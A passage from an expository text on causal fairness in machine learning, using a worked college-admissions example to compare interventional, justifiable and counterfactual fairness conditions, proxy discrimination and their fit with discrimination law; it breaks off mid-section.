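The admissions example shows how much the result can depend on whether the proxy comes early in the graph, as hobby does, or late, as department does. Men's admission rate exceeds women's by 11.2 points. If women played chess as often as men and then chose departments as women with those hobbies do now, 63.6% of them would get in, and the gap would become 8 points in women's favour. If instead the college sent women to departments at random in the proportions that men choose, only 31.6% would get in, and the gap would grow to 24 points in men's favour. A claim that some gap remains "after adjustment" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which variable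 was adjusted.

### Features that are part of what sex is

The other objection is that causal graphs misrepresent what kind of thing sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make it in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, where they argue against modularity, the assumption that Pearl calls autonomy. This objection does not depend on what experimenters can do.

1. An arrow from sex to department choice represents a mechanism that one can cut while everything else in the graph, including what "sex" refers to, stays the same.
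2. Sex is a social status, and it consists partly of patterns such as more men than women applying to study mathematics.
3. Changing what a status consists of changes the status.
4. Therefore nobody can cut the arrow and leave sex the same, and the graph presents a part of sex as one of its effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the difference between causing and constituting with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility and to Sunday Mass. By modularity, setting the Mass variable to "Saturday service at a synagogue" for everyone would leave Catholicism and its other effects unchanged. That is absurd, because the Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They grant that a particular Catholic may reject the Pope and skip Mass, but their claim is about the category, which one unusual member does not change.

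They also argue that a mere trait could not be the basis of discrimination in the relevant sense. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be irrational and unkind, but this would differ from rejecting women, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If people with attached earlobes were steered away from mathematics and towards the humanities, being in that group would mean more than having a certain kind of ear, and there would be a reason to protect it. The "indirect effects" in the graph therefore make the "direct effect" discriminatory.

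This objection applies to arrows that connect facts about people, such as G → D. It does not apply to the classifier's own equation, since a program gives department the same weight even if the meaning of studying computer science changes. The objection therefore affects a fairness condition that lets influence pass through people's hobbies and choices, but not one that sets every input of the classifier. Intervening on socioeconomic conditions instead of race does not avoid the problem, because those conditions may be part of what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that such a counterfactual is even useful, because how a college would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men need not show whether it discriminates in the actual world.

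The earlobe argument explains well why people protect sex, but a modeller can leave that explanation outside the graph and let S stand for the sex recorded on a form. The explanation is harder to leave out when the modeller labels variables. If applying less often to certain departments is part of a woman's social position, then a college that labels department "resolving" has excused part of how it treats people by sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a category as the basis for debating such labels, but they give no procedure for checking a classifier against such a diagram.

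### Pearl's defence

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the first premise of the manipulability argument. By his definition, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, as hormone levels and height respond to sex. He was answering the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who claimed that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same body mass index with different risks of death. Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) stands for a minimal change that fixes obesity at x and leaves everything else alone, as if "Lady Nature" had made it. It does not refer to diet or exercise. Physicians likewise discuss the effects of blood pressure without saying how to raise or lower it.

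On this reading, Pr(Y | do(X=x)) is a statement about a model's equations, and the obvious worry is that it is about nothing else. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, offers three uses for such a quantity:

- It limits what any future intervention could achieve by way of X.
- It constrains the effects of interventions that are already possible. In a linear chain I → X → Y with coefficients a and b, the effect of I on Y is ab. If b is zero, no diet that works only by lowering cholesterol will lengthen anyone's life.
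- It can serve as an intermediate step in a calculation, as complex numbers do, even if it has no empirical content of its own.

Pearl adds that researchers can test such claims indirectly, by checking the independences the graph implies or by randomising another variable in it. He concludes that researchers need to separate manipulable from non-manipulable variables only when designing actual experiments.

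Pearl names gender and race among his non-manipulable variables, but his worked examples are cholesterol, smoking and tar in the lungs, which interventions can change. Diet changes cholesterol, for example, so it can serve as I at the start of the chain. No college programme changes applicants' gender. A programme could offer girls chess lessons, but these act on hobby, which is downstream of gender. The limits and constraints are therefore of little use here, which leaves the intermediate step and the indirect tests. These two uses are enough to make Pr(Ŷ | do(G=g)) well defined once someone has supplied a graph.

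It does not address the objection of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who deny that the graph is a correct description. Pearl had argued against the philosopher Nancy Cartwright that one can always imagine taking hold of a component and stopping it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond in a footnote that taking hold of a social category turns it into something else, which may have different effects.

### Taking race apart

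Mossé and colleagues review several attempts to keep race in causal models by intervening on some part or sign of it. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed that race is a "bundle of sticks", such as names, neighbourhoods and skin colour, some of which one can change separately. Kohler-Hausmann also worries that changing one feature can alter how the others fit together. If experimenters flooded a city with job applications from people called Jamal, employers might stop associating the name with Black applicants.

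In 2011, James Greiner and Rubin suggested studying the *perception* of race, which an experimenter can influence. But if a name and a university partly make up race, changing how an employer perceives someone's race also changes how they perceive the name and the university.

Naftali Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, treats names as signals that race causes, so experimenters can vary them without changing race. Mossé and colleagues object that this works only if everything one might vary is a signal of race and not part of it. Race would then consist of little beyond appearance and ancestry, a view the constructivists reject.

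Their own solution uses two models. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. In one model, it pecks because the object is crimson, and in a coarser model, it pecks because the object is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, but modularity has to hold only within each model, and the two variables are in separate models. A function called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if intervening on the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the colour. Race is likewise a coarse variable, and appearance, ancestry and social position correspond to the shades.

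This solves the logical problem, but consistency is hard to achieve. Suppose gender in the admissions example consists of a recorded sex, a typical hobby and a typical department. We can then move an applicant from "woman" towards "man" in three ways. Changing the recorded sex makes no difference to the original classifier, adding chess raises the chance of admission by 40 points, and switching to computer science lowers it by 20. The shades of red all produced the same pecking, but these three changes have different effects, two of them in opposite directions.

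Mossé and colleagues allow the consistency to be approximate and the separate effects to be combined, but they say that how to combine them is partly a normative choice. They consider it largely an empirical question whether race has effects uniform enough to count as a single cause.

Another choice is whom to compare. In one of their examples, a man and a woman give identical answers in the same job interview, both wearing skirts and make-up. The study holds clothing fixed, but it compares a woman who follows the conventions of dress with a man who breaks them. An auditor may want that comparison, or it may miss how the employer treats men and women who dress conventionally.

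We can use the same framework to state the question Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to ask in causal terms. We can ask how an employer would have treated someone of another race, and also how the employer would have treated the same person if race itself consisted of different things.

### Setting a proxy, or nothing at all

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid most of this dispute by changing the variable inside do( ). They consider interventions on race or gender very hard to conceptualise, especially for an individual, so they intervene on a proxy such as a name. They also prefer proxies because, in practice, developers often have only an imperfect measurement of the protected attribute.

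If a classifier meets their condition for a name, its developer can claim that changing the name, along with everything the change would cause, leaves the distribution of decisions the same. This claim does not cover routes that bypass the name, which is how the bonus for men in the first table went unnoticed. The constructivist objection also applies in a milder form, since a name may get its meaning from race and so be part of race. But a developer who makes a claim only about the name does not need to settle whether it is part of race.

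The claim also depends on which name the variable stands for. Changing the name on a form affects only what the classifier reads, as in experiments that swap names on résumés. Changing the name a child receives at birth could affect how teachers treat the child, and so the grades that later appear on the form. The notation do(name = n) could describe either intervention, and a classifier could meet the fairness condition under one but not the other.

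Recent work has not settled on one choice. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* sets the group variable directly to consider how a person would have performed in another group. Its example is low and high socioeconomic status, which is easier to imagine changing than race.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, tests a model without intervening on any variable. He computes how much each feature contributed to each decision and trains a second program to guess the protected attribute from these contributions. If the program guesses better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. The test requires no causal graph and no view on what race is, but it cannot allow for a legitimate route from the protected attribute to the decision. For the original admissions classifier, the program would guess an applicant's gender correctly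 82% of the time from the contributions of hobby and department, so the classifier would fail the test even if the college had good reasons for using both.

### What "proxy discrimination" can mean

A classifier that fails a condition on a proxy may be accused of proxy discrimination, a term with several senses. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks these senses down into seven elements. The table applies the elements to the original admissions classifier, with hobby as the proxy and gender as the target.

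| Element | Meaning | Admissions classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy can stand in for the target | Hobby alone identifies gender 80% of the time |
| Proxy use | The proxy influences the decision | Chess adds 40 points within each department |
| Target unused | The classifier does not use the target | Gender is not an input |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions are associated with the target | 55.6% of men and 44.4% of women get in |
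| Consequential | Using the proxy produces that impact | Without hobby, women would have the higher rate |
| Substitution | The classifier uses the proxy because it does not use the target | Depends on how developers trained it |
| Capacity-induced use | The classifier uses the proxy because it can stand in for the target | Depends on how developers trained it |

Tschantz says that Kilbertus and colleagues require capacity and use. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz require capacity-induced use. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's policy on when to bring a disparate impact case amounts to requiring capacity, use and impact. Some authors require only capacity, calling a postcode a proxy for race merely because the two are correlated.

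An equation for Pr(Ŷ | do(H=h)) tests only whether the classifier uses hobby (H). Whether hobby can stand in for gender is judged earlier, when someone labels it a proxy. The equation also doesn't show why the classifier came to rely on hobby. Finding that out would require intervening on the training, for example by giving the classifier access to gender and checking whether it then stops using hobby.

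As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Prince and Schwarcz's sense of proxy discrimination depends on why the proxy predicts the outcome. An insurer that uses membership of a support group for Huntington's disease to predict health costs is engaging in proxy discrimination, because it is relying on the gene behind the disease. A hiring program that scores vocabulary may disadvantage religious applicants if education both widens vocabulary and weakens belief. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary then predicts performance through education, not religion, but it may still be unlawful indirect discrimination.

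### How well an interventional test fits the law

European law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is worse treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. The distinction matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination as proportionate but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and it can include the use of a proxy that is "inextricably linked" to the characteristic. In *Dekker*, for example, the European Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was a decision based on sex. Weerts and colleagues propose that a claimant should show both that the proxy has such a link (capacity) and that the decision used the proxy (use).

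The condition of Kilbertus and colleagues has the same two parts but defines both differently. Their proxies must be downstream of the protected attribute, so a feature that only shares a common cause with race does not qualify, however well it predicts race. But their condition is broader than the legal test in another respect, because hobby can count as a proxy even though an 80–20 split in chess playing is a much weaker link than the one between pregnancy and sex.

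Their notion of use is also broader. Weerts and colleagues imagine a program that ranks applicants for a programming job by years of experience and gives almost no weight to their degree subject. Studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, so setting the subject changes their experience and therefore their ranking. The interventional test could therefore find proxy discrimination by degree subject in a model that barely uses it. Similarly, setting hobby changes the admission rate of the department-only classifier in the first table by 8 points, even though hobby is not one of its inputs. Weerts and colleagues warn that even their own framework is not a complete test, since a model that passes it may still be directly discriminatory.

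In the United States, disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification. Most scholars have therefore assumed that a developer avoids it by leaving out the protected attribute, unless someone picked the other features to disadvantage a group. Failing a proxy condition would not by itself establish disparate treatment.

A condition that sets sex itself looks closer to American law. In *Bostock* (2020), the Supreme Court described the but-for test under Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination, as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But the justices disagreed about what the one thing was in the case of a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority changed his sex and held fixed his attraction to men, so they compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenters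 changed his sex and held fixed his attraction to the same sex, so they compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The do-operator can express either comparison, but it doesn't determine which one to use.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also point out that Title VII covers cases where sex was one motivating factor among others, whereas Pearl seems to regard the direct effect of sex as what the statute prohibits. An employer can therefore break the law even if the decision would have been the same without that factor, and a test that checks only for changed decisions would not detect the violation.

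The but-for test also concerns a particular person, whereas an interventional condition compares distributions. Suppose a program admits men who play chess and women who do not. It admits 80% of men and 80% of women, so setting gender leaves the admission rate unchanged and the condition holds. Yet the program rejects every woman who plays chess, and would have admitted each of them had she been a man who played chess.

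## Writing the fairness condition

An interventional fairness condition requires the probability of a decision to stay the same when someone changes one variable from outside. Conditions differ in which variable changes and what happens to the other variables, so a classifier can satisfy one condition exactly and violate another by 24 percentage points.

### Setting only the protected attribute

The shortest condition sets nothing but the protected attribute:

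Pr(Ŷ=y | do(S=s)) = Pr(Ŷ=y | do(S=s′)) for every decision y and all values s and s′.

The difference between the two sides is called the total effect of S on the decision. It combines the influence along every directed path from S to Ŷ, so the condition requires the net influence to be zero. The original admissions classifier fails the condition by 0.112 (55.6% against 44.4%).

In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) describe the total effect as the causal version of the gap that demographic parity measures. The two are equal when S has no parents, as in the admissions example, but they can differ when S and the decision share a cause. Their example is a system that decides which teachers to fire. The attribute that should not count against a teacher is whether her class started the year at a high or a low level. Half of the schools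 are in high-income areas, where 80% of classes start at a high level, and half are in low-income areas, where 20% do.

| Class at the start of the year | Fired in low-income areas | Fired in high-income areas | Observed rate | Rate if every class started at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level | 2% | 6.75% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Low level | 1% | 25% | 5.8% | 13% |

The observed rates are equal because few teachers in high-income areas have low-level classes, so the 25% carries little weight. When we set the level, both kinds of area get equal weight, and the rate for low-level classes is about three times the rate for high-level ones.

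The condition on do(S=s) allows no exception for a legitimate route, so the department-only classifier fails it by 12.8 points even if the college is entitled to consider department. The condition can also miss open discrimination when opposing influences offset each other.

Salimi and colleagues show this with a college that has two departments, A and B. Half of the applicants choose each department, half are qualified, and gender, department and qualification are all independent. Department A admits only qualified men, and department B admits only qualified women. If everyone were a man, the college would admit the qualified applicants to A, or 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of all applicants. If everyone were a woman, it would admit the qualified applicants to B, which is also 1/4. (The paper prints 1/2 for both, but its equations give 1/4.) The two rates are equal, so the condition holds even though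 A rejects every woman and B rejects every man.

### Setting a proxy

The main condition of Kilbertus and colleagues sets a proxy P, such as a first name, and leaves S alone:

Pr(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P=p′)) for all values p and p′.

This condition forbids any overall influence of the proxy on the decision, including influence through other features. Kilbertus and colleagues also give a weaker version that compares only the expected value of Ŷ. The two versions are equivalent for a yes-or-no decision, but not for a score. Suppose a program gave everyone with one name a score of 0.5, and everyone with another name a score of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average scores would match, but a college that admitted people with scores above 0.6 would admit nobody with the first name and half of those with the second.

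A further variant has the name "individual proxy discrimination". A classifier is free of it if, for every value x of the features,

Pr(Ŷ | do(P=p), X=x) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P=p′), X=x) for all values p and p′.

This requirement is different from the main condition, not a stricter form of it. The program computes Ŷ from the proxy and the features, perhaps with a random draw of its own, so nothing else about the applicant matters once P and X are known. The left-hand side is the program's output for p and x, and the right-hand side is its output for p′ and x. The equation holds whenever the program does not use the proxy as an input, and it fails if the proxy changes the output for some x that can occur with both values. An engineer can check this by running the program, without a causal graph.

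Ignoring the proxy can conflict with the main condition, because the proxy may still affect the prediction through the features. In the admissions example, let hobby be the proxy and department the only feature. Playing chess raises the share of people who apply to computer science from 30% to 70%, and applying there lowers the chance of admission by 0.2. Playing chess therefore lowers the chance of admission even if the classifier ignores hobby.

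| Chance of admission | Rate if everyone plays chess / no one does | Advantage of chess players within a department |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 − 0.2D | 46% / 54% | none |
| 0.5 + 0.08H − 0.2D | 44% / 44% | 8 points |

The classifier that ignores hobby fails the main condition by 8 points. The other classifier meets it by giving chess players a bonus to offset their choice of department, so it has to treat people in the same department differently. A college cannot both ignore hobby and meet the main condition unless it drops department too or chess stops affecting where people apply. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature, ignoring the proxy also satisfies the main condition.

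The word "individual" is also misleading. The equation uses the features people have after the proxy has changed, so the people with X=x on the left side may not be the same people as on the right. If everyone played chess, the applicants to computer science would include many who would otherwise have applied elsewhere.

### Setting other variables at the same time

Salimi and colleagues deal with both weaknesses of the condition on do(S=s) by setting other variables along with S. Let K be any set of variables that excludes S and Ŷ. A classifier is K-fair if

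Pr(Ŷ=y | do(S=s), do(K=k)) = Pr(Ŷ=y | do(S=s′), do(K=k))

for every decision y, all values s and s′, and every value k of the variables in K. Setting K=k cuts off the influence of S through those variables and tests what remains. With K empty, this is the condition on do(S=s) again.

The two-department college is not K-fair for K = {department}. If everyone applied to department A, it would admit half of the applicants if they were men and none if they were women.

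The original admissions classifier has four possible sets K, and the gap between men and women differs for each.

| Variables set along with gender | Men's admission rate minus women's | Routes from gender that remain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.112 | all three |
| department | 0.24 | G → H → Ŷ |
| hobby | −0.08 | G → D → Ŷ |
| hobby and department | 0 | none |

When we set the department, only men's advantage from playing chess more often remains. When we set the hobby, men's probability of applying to computer science is still 0.4 higher than women's, which puts men at a disadvantage of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The gaps are the same whichever value we choose for the department or hobby.

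Salimi and colleagues (2019) defined a classifier as *interventionally fair* if it is K-fair for every set K. This means that S cannot influence the decision under any combination of settings. The condition is very demanding. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019) point out in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* that Berkeley's admissions would fail it because gender affected them through the choice of department.

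They therefore propose *justifiable fairness*, which requires K-fairness only for the sets K that contain all the admissible variables. Every intervention then holds the admissible variables fixed, so influence through them is never treated as unfair. With no admissible variables, justifiable fairness is the same as interventional fairness in the 2019 sense.

If the college labels only department admissible, it has to check K = {department} and K = {hobby, department}. The original classifier fails by 0.24 on K = {department}. If the college labels only hobby admissible, the classifier fails by 0.08 in the other direction. The classifier is justifiably fair only if the college labels both admissible.

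### Why blocking every path is enough

Salimi and colleagues prove that a classifier is justifiably fair if every directed path from S to Ŷ passes through an admissible variable. Checking the paths in the graph is less laborious than checking every set K. The proof uses the cut graph, which is the graph after surgery on S and K.

1. Take any set K that contains all the admissible variables, and set S=s and K=k. The surgery removes every arrow into S and into the variables in K.
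2. Suppose a directed path from S to Ŷ survived. Surgery only removes arrows, so this path was also in the original graph, and it must pass through an admissible variable. But that variable is in K, so the surgery removed the arrow leading into it. No directed path survives.
3. To compute Ŷ in the altered model, we start with its equation and work backwards through the equations of its causes. This never reaches S, since otherwise a directed path would lead from S to Ŷ.
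4. The value s therefore plays no part in the calculation. Ŷ has the same distribution for every s, so the classifier is K-fair. Since K was arbitrary, the classifier is justifiably fair.

The truncated factorisation gives the same result. The factors for variables that are not upstream of Ŷ sum to 1, and s does not appear in the remaining factors.

The proof also shows that once the admissible variables are set, changing S leaves the decision unchanged for every value of the noise terms, and so for every individual. This is stronger than equal distributions. The proof does not assume faithfulness, and it holds for any structural equations that fit the graph.

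A classifier therefore passes if its only inputs are admissible variables and variables that are not downstream of S. Zuo and colleagues state this as a lemma for the case where every input is admissible. The department-only classifier passes if department is admissible.

#### The converse

If the distribution is faithful to the graph, the converse of the theorem also holds, so a justifiably fair classifier has no directed path from S to Ŷ that avoids the admissible variables. To see why, suppose there is such a path, and let K contain every variable not on it, including all the admissible ones. Setting K leaves the path as the only connection between S and Ŷ. By faithfulness, Ŷ then depends on S, so the classifier is not K-fair.

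Salimi and colleagues say that only the chosen path survives the surgery, but this is true only if the path has no shortcuts. If we chose G → H → D → Ŷ in the admissions graph, K would be empty, so the arrows G → D and H → Ŷ would survive too. Choosing a shortest path avoids the problem. The argument also requires faithfulness to hold for the distribution after the surgery, whereas the usual assumption concerns the observed data.

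The proof shows why the definition covers so many sets. Influences along different routes can offset each other, as in the classifier with the heavier penalty for computer science. But for each route, some set K blocks all the others, so nothing offsets the influence along the route that remains. With department set, the gap for that classifier is 0.24. The only influence that can go undetected is one that vanishes along a single route.

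Under faithfulness, justifiable fairness amounts to the absence of unresolved discrimination, the path criterion that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed two years earlier. An equation also gives the size of a violation, which Zuo and colleagues use to define an approximate version that allows the two probabilities to differ by at most a chosen ε. A college can learn from the graph alone that hobby opens a forbidden route, but not whether that route makes a difference of 24 points or 0.24.

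### How "interventional fairness" changed its meaning

Later papers kept the name but usually test a single set K. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, require equality only when S and the admissible variables are set, and call this "causal fairness". Zuo and colleagues (2024) use the same equation under the name "interventional fairness" and credit it to Salimi and colleagues. The most recent papers, such as Chikahara's *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026), do the same. In Chikahara's example, an employer hires for physically demanding work. Physical test scores are admissible, and the employer's predictions must not depend on gender or nationality once those scores are set.

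*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) defines interventional fairness in a third way, by setting only the protected attribute. This is the condition on the total effect.

The change had already begun in the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues. The survey gives the 2019 definition in full, but applies it to a hiring example by setting all the remaining variables at once, without checking any smaller set. The original admissions classifier would pass this check because the gap is 0 when hobby and department are both set, even though it is 0.112 when neither is set.

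These differences can reverse a verdict. The table applies each meaning, along with justifiable fairness, to three cases.

| Case | Every K (Salimi and colleagues) | Every K that contains the admissible variables (justifiable fairness) | Admissible variables only (Zuo and colleagues; Chikahara) | No other variable (Mesinovic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department-only classifier, department admissible | fails | holds | holds | fails |
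| Heavier penalty for computer science, department admissible | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| Two-department college, qualification admissible | fails | fails | holds | holds |

In the last row, if we set everyone's qualification to "qualified", the college admits half of the men and half of the women. If we also set the department, the college admits everyone of one sex and no one of the other. Testing only the admissible variables therefore allows influences along inadmissible routes to offset each other, which justifiable fairness was designed to prevent.

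The narrower meaning is easier to check, however. If an application form has 20 inadmissible variables, justifiable fairness requires checking 2²⁰ sets K, more than a million, while the later condition requires checking one. A developer who knows the whole graph can avoid these checks by using the path theorem, but that means forbidding every inadmissible route. A developer who wants to keep some of the information on those routes needs a quantity to measure and reduce.

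A claim that a classifier is "interventionally fair" thus means little without a list of the variables that were set.

### Observing a variable instead of setting it

Many comparisons in practice observe the admissible variable rather than set it. A college that compares men and women *within* computer science is estimating a conditional interventional probability, Pr(Ŷ | do(S=s), Z=z), where Z=z is observed after setting S. For the original admissions classifier, this comparison gives a third figure for the gap.

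| Probability of admission | If everyone is a man | If everyone is a woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pr(Ŷ=1 \| do(G=g)) | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.112 |
| Pr(Ŷ=1 \| do(G=g), do(D=1)) | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Pr(Ŷ=1 \| do(G=g), D=1) | 0.551 | 0.422 | 0.129 |

The gap of 0.112 includes the effect of men's tendency to choose computer science, which is harder to get into. Men's probability of applying there is 0.64 higher, which lowers their overall admission rate by 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.128 and reduces the gap from 0.24 to 0.112. Setting the department removes this effect and leaves the 0.24 that comes from chess.

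Observing the department gives only 0.129 because of the collider. The women who choose computer science play chess more often than women in general. If department is admissible and hobby is not, the college should use the 0.24.

#### A gap where there is no discrimination

Conditioning on the observed department can also create a gender gap in admission rates where there was none. Suppose the college admits exactly the qualified applicants, so Ŷ = Q, where qualification Q and gender G are independent fair coin flips. Both affect the choice of department D (G → D ← Q). Women (G=0) choose department 1 with probability 0.5, whether or not they are qualified. Men (G=1) choose it with probability 0.8 if they are qualified and 0.2 if they are not.

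In department 1, 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of the male applicants and 50% of the female applicants are qualified. The department admits men and women at these same rates, so the observed gap is 0.3 in men's favour. In the other department, the gap is also 0.3, but in women's favour.

If the college assigns everyone to department 1, it admits the qualified half of the men and the qualified half of the women, so the gap is 0. Gender has no directed path to the decision. D is a collider, so observing it makes gender and qualification dependent. Setting D removes both arrows into it, which leaves gender and qualification independent.

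This problem arises only when Z is downstream of S, because the two sides of the equation may then describe different people. If S is gender and Z is age, the problem does not arise, because setting a different gender does not change anyone's age. The applicants aged 30 are the same people under both settings, so comparing them is harmless.

#### Two colleges with the same pattern

The collider case simplifies an example from Salimi and colleagues, who compare two colleges in which department is admissible.

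| | Department A admits (men / women) | Department B admits (men / women) | Whole college admits (men / women) | Basis for admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College I | 80% / 20% | 20% / 80% | 32% / 32% | hobby, which coincides with gender |
| College II | 100% / 80% | 44.4% / 20% | 50% / 50% | qualification |

Both colleges admit men and women at equal rates overall but at unequal rates within each department. College I discriminates, with a gap of 60 percentage points when the department is set by intervention, while College II has no such gap. In College II, 10% of the men apply to department A and all of them are qualified, while half of the women apply there and 80% of them are qualified. Neither overall rates nor rates within departments are enough to distinguish the two colleges. That requires the causal graph, which shows what connects gender with the decision.

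#### Equal rates within a department can hide a gap

A comparison within departments may seem cautious, in that it could raise a false alarm but not miss unfairness. Galhotra and colleagues give some support for this: under their assumption of faithfulness, if Ŷ is independent of S given the admissible variables, then the classifier is also fair when those variables are set. The collider case shows that the converse is false.

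But a developer can tune a classifier to pass. Suppose the college notices the 12.9-point gap within each department and subtracts 0.129 from every man's chance of admission. Men and women in the same department now get in at equal rates, but with the department set, the gap falls only from 0.24 to 0.111. The college based its correction on the women who chose computer science, most of whom play chess, rather than on women in general. The tuning produces an independence that the graph does not imply, so faithfulness no longer holds and Galhotra and colleagues' result does not apply.

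### Equal distributions and reversed individuals

Equal distributions can hide unfairness to individuals, as in the program that admits men who play chess and women who do not. Salimi and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a college tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Setting every applicant's gender to man or to woman leaves the probability of admission at one half. But with the same coin toss, each applicant would have received the opposite decision had their gender been different.

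If the coin is not among the recorded variables, the only possible K is the empty set, and the college is interventionally fair even in the stricter 2019 sense. If the coin is recorded, the condition on do(S=s) alone still holds, but K = {coin} reveals the reversal, since the college admits all men and no women when the coin is set to heads. A test over every K can therefore detect more unfairness when more of the inputs to a decision are recorded.

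#### Counterfactual fairness

Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims at the individual directly. Write Ŷ(S←s) for the decision a person would receive if S were s. The condition is

Pr(Ŷ(S←s′)=y | X=x, S=s) = Pr(Ŷ(S←s)=y | X=x, S=s)

for every decision y, all features x, and all values s and s′. Here X=x and S=s describe the person as they are *before* the change. They serve as the evidence about the person's noise terms in Pearl's abduction step. In the conditional interventional probability Pr(Ŷ | do(S=s), Z=z), by contrast, one observes Z after the change.

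Counterfactual fairness also misses the unfairness in the coin-toss example if the coin is unrecorded. The condition uses a person's known features and gender but not the decision they received, and we can't infer how the coin fell from features or gender. The probability of admission is therefore 1/2 on both sides. Salimi and colleagues report that Kusner's team confirmed this. If the coin is one of the features, x includes how it fell, and the condition is violated, as it should be.

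To see where the two approaches really differ, move the coin from the decision to the hobby. The college admits everyone who plays chess and no one else, and half of the men and half of the women play. Two models fit these facts:

- In one model, a coin decides who plays, and people play on heads whatever their gender.
- In the other, men play on heads and women play on tails.

The interventional probabilities are the same in both models. Setting gender gives an admission rate of 1/2, and setting hobby admits all the players and none of the others, so the classifier is K-fair for every K. In the first model it is also counterfactually fair. In the second it is as unfair to individuals as it could be. A man who plays chess must have had heads, so as a woman he would not have played, and the college would have rejected him. Yet nobody could tell which model is right from records of gender,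 hobby and admission, or from an experiment that set gender or hobby.

#### The case for each notion

The argument for counterfactual fairness is that it addresses what a rejected applicant wants to know, which is whether she would have been accepted as a man. If so, she has a complaint, and pointing to a man who would have been rejected as a woman does not answer it.

The argument for interventional fairness is that we can test it using only the graph and data on all the variables in it, without knowing the equations or the noise. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, Kusner's team could test counterfactual fairness because they assumed the model's full structure, including the unobserved variables, and then estimated the distribution of those variables from the data.

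The admissions example shows how much such assumptions can matter. A man who plays chess and applied to computer science has a 60% chance of admission under the original classifier. Under the equations given at the start, women play chess when U_H is below 0.2, and his chance as a woman would have been 45.6%. If women instead play when U_H is above 0.8, just as many women play and every interventional probability stays the same. But this man's U_H was below 0.8, so as a woman he would not have played, and his chance would have been 37.8%.

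The two notions also differ on legitimate routes. Kusner and colleagues' equation makes no exception for admissible variables, so the department-only classifier fails it because some men would have chosen another department if they had been women. Justifiable fairness lets the college accept the route through department. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness can allow it too, but they require still stronger assumptions.

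Salimi and colleagues argue that interventional fairness, with every K included, is the strongest condition one can test from data. Chikahara makes a more modest comparison, describing the narrower version as a group-level notion and counterfactual fairness as an individual-level one. A developer can rerun the program on the same inputs and the same random draw with only the gender changed. This would catch the college that tosses coins, one applicant at a time, but it can't show how an applicant's hobbies or choice of department would have differed. On that question, an interventional condition supports claims about groups, while claims about any one applicant depend on equations that nobody has observed.

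## Computing the interventional probabilities when the graph is known

A condition such as equal Pr(Ŷ | do(G=g), do(D=d)) describes applicants whose gender and department someone has set, and no college has records of such applicants. A college can still calculate these probabilities from its ordinary records if it knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs* (Perković, 2019) notes that every interventional probability is then identifiable, meaning computable from the graph and the distribution of the observed data.

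### From the graph to a number

The calculation has four steps.

1. Delete every arrow into the variables we set.
2. Write the truncated factorisation, with one factor for each variable we leave alone.
3. Replace the factor for Ŷ with the classifier's own rule.
4. Sum over every variable except Ŷ and those we set.

Suppose the college treats hobby as a proxy and wants to know the admission rate if everyone played chess, Pr(Ŷ=1 | do(H=1)). Step 1 deletes G → H. Step 2 gives Pr(g) · Pr(d | g, H=1) · Pr(Ŷ=1 | H=1, d), and step 3 replaces the last factor with 0.8 − 0.2d. If everyone played, 90% of men and 50% of women would choose computer science, so the classifier would admit 62% of men and 70% of women, or 66% overall. If nobody played, it would admit 30% of men and 38% of women, or 34% overall. Playing chess therefore raises the admission rate by 32 percentage points.

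In the records, 63.6% of players and 36.4% of non-players get in, a difference of 27.2 points. This difference understates the players' advantage because most players are men, and men apply more often to the department that is harder to get into.

Step 3 saves some estimation because the college can read the classifier's rule from the program. It still has to estimate the shares that describe people, such as the proportion of female chess players who choose computer science.

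### Adjusting and weighting

When we set only one variable, two shortcuts avoid writing out the whole product. Let V be the variable and pa the values of its parents. Setting V=v removes V's own factor, which is the same as dividing the joint probability by Pr(v | pa):

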